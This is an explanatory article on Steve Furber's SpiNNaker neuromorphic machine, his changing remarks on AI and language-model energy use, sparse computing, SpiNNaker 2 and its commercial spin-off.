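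By 2023 Furber's assessment was much more sober. Shortly before he retired, he told Gazettabyte that SpiNNaker could produce radical new insights into the brain but had not yet done so, "which is a bit disappointing for me". In October, just after the Human Brain Project ended, he told cdyf.me that it would be "false" to claim SpiNNaker had transformed brain science. Its more modest contribution was to let other groups in the project try out hypotheses and new learning rules and see how effective and biologically plausible they were. He said scientists knew a lot about the brain's components, but how the brain works as an information processor was "still a mystery to science".

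A bigger machine would probably not have changed this. Manchester opened a half-million-core version to the project's researchers in 2016, and Furber told Gazettabyte that none of them were troubled by having only half the planned cores. In 2019 he had told ideaXme that in the two and a half years before the full machine was ready, people "were still working out what to do with" the half they had. In 2004 he had treated computing power and knowledge of the brain as separate problems. The machine went a long way towards solving the first, but its users still didn't know enough about the brain to make full use of it.

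## 2023 to 2026: Furber's comments after large language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models famous, in November 2022. Furber has said little in public about these models since then, and nearly all of it is about how much energy they use.

Furber told Gazettabyte in 2023 that "mainstream AI has made these huge advances but at huge cost". Training a leading network then took weeks and vast amounts of power, and he wondered whether neuromorphic computing could change that. In the interviewer's paraphrase, he saw a consensus emerging that neuromorphic computing and mainstream AI would eventually converge. But he said it was "still an open question" whether machines like SpiNNaker would affect mainstream AI. He thought they might run some large AI applications on much less power.

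He went further in June 2024, when the hosts of the engineering podcast Circuit Break asked him about the state of neural networks and AI. During the 20 years he had spent on SpiNNaker, he said, the networks used in AI had "come from nowhere to being absolutely the dominant technology". He also said the leading language models had "completely unsustainable energy demands". Their connections are dense, meaning each unit in a layer typically takes input from every unit in the previous layer, while the brain's connections and activity are both sparse. If engineers could make an effective language model equally sparse, he said, its energy use might fall by orders of magnitude. Nobody had "compellingly demonstrated" this, but he thought "we're not far off".

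In his 2015 lecture, Furber presented brain research as the way to true artificial intelligence, whereas in 2024 he presented brain-like design as a way to make existing AI cheaper to run. The two views are compatible, and he has not withdrawn the first. In *Stephen Furber*, an undated University of Manchester questionnaire, he names "Understanding the brain" as the biggest challenge in data science and AI, and hopes that progress on it will help to overcome "current AI roadblocks". The page lists a prize he won in 2022 and a job he left in September 2023, so he probably wrote his answers between those dates, perhaps before ChatGPT was released.

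Furber does not say in any of these remarks whether language models are intelligent, or how close they are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Neither subject appears in the summary of his 45-minute podcast interview, *ARM Inventor Steve Furber on SpiNNaker 1, 2, and Beyond* (Brains and Machines, 2023).

In October 2023, Furber told cdyf.me that his favourite film was *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he praised its spacecraft for moving more realistically than those in *Star Wars*. When the interviewer observed that the film's AI themes were still topical, Furber agreed that nothing had replaced HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, as "an illustration of the ultimate threat". He was talking about cinema and didn't say that he expected a real HAL.

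### How his talk abstracts changed

Furber's abstracts became less bold over the years, but the biggest change came long before ChatGPT. His abstract in *The SpiNNaker Project*, written for a talk at the University of Waterloo in Canada, contains both striking claims from his 2015 lecture: that no machine has convincingly passed the Turing test and that talk of the singularity is "specious". He adds that existing systems "do not come close" to the kind of thinking Turing had in mind.

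The abstract on the Waterloo page dates from about 2013, although the page carries a notice about videos from 2023. In the abstract, Furber describes SpiNNaker as 15 years in conception and 8 in construction. He began work on associative memory in 1998 and received funding for the chip in 2005, so both figures point to 2013. His abstract for the bluedot festival, *Building Brains*, gives the figures as 18 and 10 years, which suggests about 2016. It still mentions the Turing test but no longer mentions the singularity.

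By September 2023, Furber had also dropped the Turing test. His abstract for *Building Brains* (Furber, 2023), a talk with the same title as the festival one, starts instead with Carver Mead, the engineer who introduced neuromorphic computing in the 1980s. Mead had noticed that similar equations describe electrons flowing through a transistor at very low voltage and ions flowing through channels in a neuron. Furber still says SpiNNaker is meant to help explain how the brain processes information, but he makes no claim there about how far machines are from thinking.

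He therefore dropped the word "specious" too early for language models to be the reason. He might have dropped the Turing test because of them, but he was also speaking at a specialist workshop, where an introduction about Turing may have seemed unnecessary.

### The Turing test and mathematics

The claim about the Turing test would now be false. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online panel. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

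Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing this character, as the human in 73% of its games. They were therefore right only 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. They picked Meta's LLaMa 3.1, playing the same character, in 56% of its games. When GPT-4.5 did not play the character, interrogators were right in 64% of its games, which still met Turing's forecast of at most 70% correct identifications.

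Passing doesn't show that a machine thinks as people do. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, was given no character to play and won only 21% of its games, slightly fewer than the 23% won by ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. GPT-4o could do far more than ELIZA, so the test measures how human a machine seems in a short chat, and much of that depends on style. But Furber can no longer cite machines' failure at this test, as he once did, as evidence that they are far from thinking.

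Mathematics is a more demanding test of ability, because a proof has to be correct however human its author seems. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Nine days later Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled another decades-old question, the invariant subspace problem.

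The companies built these systems without a theory of how the brain processes information, so advanced mathematical reasoning, at least, did not require one. Whether this counts against Furber's statements about "true" artificial intelligence depends on what he meant by the phrase, and the only test he gave for it was Turing's.

### Hinton and Zador on what AI still needs from the brain

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, had spent decades using artificial neural networks partly to understand the brain. In May 2023, as he left Google, he told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He had come to think that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us".

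Hinton also pointed out that digital systems can share what they learn. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, let each learn from different data, and combine the changes to their weights. People have to teach one another through speech and writing, which is much slower.

Furber's comparison of connections shows that language models store a great deal of knowledge in each weight. It doesn't show that they learn more from each example than the brain does, since children learn language from far fewer words. Which learning method is better depends on whether connections or data are scarcer.

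Anthony Zador and colleagues argued in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) that AI needs neuroscience. They said AI had mastered games and was advancing in language but lagged far behind animals in dealing with the physical world. They think human intelligence is built on these physical abilities, which evolved over some 500 million years. Their proposed "embodied Turing test" requires an artificial animal to match a real one, so an artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam.

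Neither the chat results nor the new proofs refute this, because a system can prove theorems and still be unable to build a dam. Furber made a similar point in his Huffington Post essay, with his example of getting a football past opponents. Zador and colleagues also rely on the history of AI, in which neuroscience inspired early neural networks, but a field can outgrow the source of its early ideas. The question was still open in October 2026. The picture caption in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo, suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still teach AI something in the long term.

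### Why sparse computing saves energy

Furber's recent argument about energy is independent of the debate about intelligence. A clock drives an ordinary chip, which uses energy even when nothing changes. An event-driven chip computes only when a signal arrives, which is why SpiNNaker's cores sleep between spikes. Oliver Rhodes, who led SpiNNaker's real-time run of the cortical model, told Scallan (2026, *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*) that keeping data close to the processors also helps, because moving it to and from a separate memory takes a lot of energy.

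If every unit in a layer of 1,000 connects to every unit in the next layer of 1,000, passing signals from the first layer to the second takes a million multiplications. If only 5% of the first layer's units are active and the chip can skip the rest, the number falls to 50,000. If each unit also connects to only a tenth of the next layer, it falls to 5,000, a two-hundredth of the original. Furber had savings of this size in mind when he spoke of orders of magnitude.

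They are hard to achieve in a language model. Graphics chips, which run most of today's AI, are fast because they perform the same operation on large blocks of numbers at once. If the unnecessary numbers are scattered through a block, the chip usually has to fetch and process the whole block. The active units also change with every word, so a program can't simply delete the idle ones in advance.

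Serving many users at once makes this problem worse. Data centres normally process requests in batches, so that each weight they fetch from memory is used for many requests. If a single request needs a random tenth of the weights, the chip can leave the other 90% in memory. But 64 such requests, each needing its own random tenth, will together need about 99.9% of the weights.

Spiking networks are also harder to train. The usual method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A spiking neuron either fires or stays silent, so a small change in a weight often leaves its output the same, which gives the method no basis for adjusting that weight. Researchers get round this by treating the neuron during training as if it responded smoothly.

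Mainstream AI has meanwhile adopted a form of sparsity that suits its hardware. Many large models divide part of each layer into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. Graphics chips can handle this because the model skips whole blocks. Such models therefore achieve some of the saving Furber hoped for without neuromorphic hardware, though a chip that could also skip single units might save more.

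### SpiNNaker 2 and its commercial use

Manchester and the Technical University of Dresden jointly developed SpiNNaker 2. Each chip has 152 cores, up from 18 in the original SpiNNaker, and more processing power than one of the original's 48-chip boards. Each core can adjust its voltage and speed to its workload as often as every 0.1 milliseconds. It also has circuits for generating random numbers and calculating exponentials and logarithms, which brain models use heavily.

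In the full original SpiNNaker machine, stray radiation flips a bit somewhere in the chips' own memory two or three times an hour, so the designers added error correction throughout SpiNNaker 2. Trying out new chips has also become much more expensive. Furber told cdyf.me that tooling cost about £125,000 for the original and about €2 million for SpiNNaker 2.

The designers also added units for the dense arithmetic used in mainstream AI. If neuromorphic computing and mainstream AI are converging, as Furber suggested in 2023, these units are an example of neuromorphic hardware becoming more like mainstream AI hardware.

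TU Dresden switched on a machine with 35,000 of the chips and over five million cores in April 2025. In the university's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025), Furber called it "a real breakthrough in neuromorphic computing", with more than five times as many neurons as the Manchester machine. By his round figures, that would be a little over 5% of the neurons in a human brain. He praised the machine's scale and energy efficiency, and did not mention any new discovery about the brain. He had an interest in its success, since he had said on retiring that he was still helping to commercialise SpiNNaker.

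The company doing so is a Dresden spin-off founded in 2021 as SpiNNcloud. In June 2025 it announced that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had installed a system that can simulate 150 to 180 million neurons, according to insideHPC's *SpiNNcloud Deploys Brain-Inspired Supercomputer at Sandia* (2025). In October 2026 it changed its name to Sparxity to reflect its new focus on sparse computing. By then it had made more than 70,000 chips across three designs and had over 30 customers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*. One customer is the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, at the institute where researchers developed the cortical model. The centre's new machine has 656,640 cores, according to Peddie (2026) in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, which works out at 4,320 chips.

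Sparxity says its current systems do some calculations 10 times faster than other hardware and use 18 times less energy for certain machine-learning work. It aims for future chips to run very sparse AI models up to 44 times faster. The European Union is funding a successor to SpiNNaker 2 with built-in support for sparsity that changes from moment to moment, according to its research database, CORDIS.

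Published results on language models are more modest. Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues, in *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), ran what they describe as the first language model on a neuromorphic chip. The model performed as well as an LSTM, a kind of network that dominated language modelling before today's designs. The chip used significantly less energy than conventional hardware when handling one request at a time, which is when graphics chips are least efficient. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip. They reported up to three times the speed and half the energy of comparable models on a small graphics chip. That gain is useful but far from orders of magnitude, and the model was much smaller than the ones whose energy use worried Furber.

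### What British MPs heard in 2026

Witnesses to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in June 2026 did not expect neuromorphic chips to replace the hardware in AI data centres soon (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Martin Trefzer, who works on brain-inspired systems at the University of York, said AI had become locked into a "local optimum", meaning that engineers had simplified ideas from neuroscience and scaled up the result on digital machines, which uses a lot of energy. He saw the main opportunity for neuromorphic chips in devices that work away from data centres. A hearing aid might learn to interpret the sounds around its wearer, or sensors in a building might detect danger and raise the alarm themselves instead of sending all their data elsewhere.

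Trefzer thought neuromorphic ideas could also make training existing kinds of language model more efficient. He expected such short-term gains might take two to five years to reach a working prototype. Caterina Doglioni, a particle physicist at Manchester, said the first language models were already running on neuromorphic hardware, but it was unclear whether they would become as powerful as the largest conventional ones.

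Doglioni also told the MPs that the world's AI power capacity was an estimated 30 gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. That would power 1.2 billion human brains at Furber's figure of 25 watts each. She warned that more efficient chips might not reduce the total, because people tend to use a technology more as it becomes cheaper.
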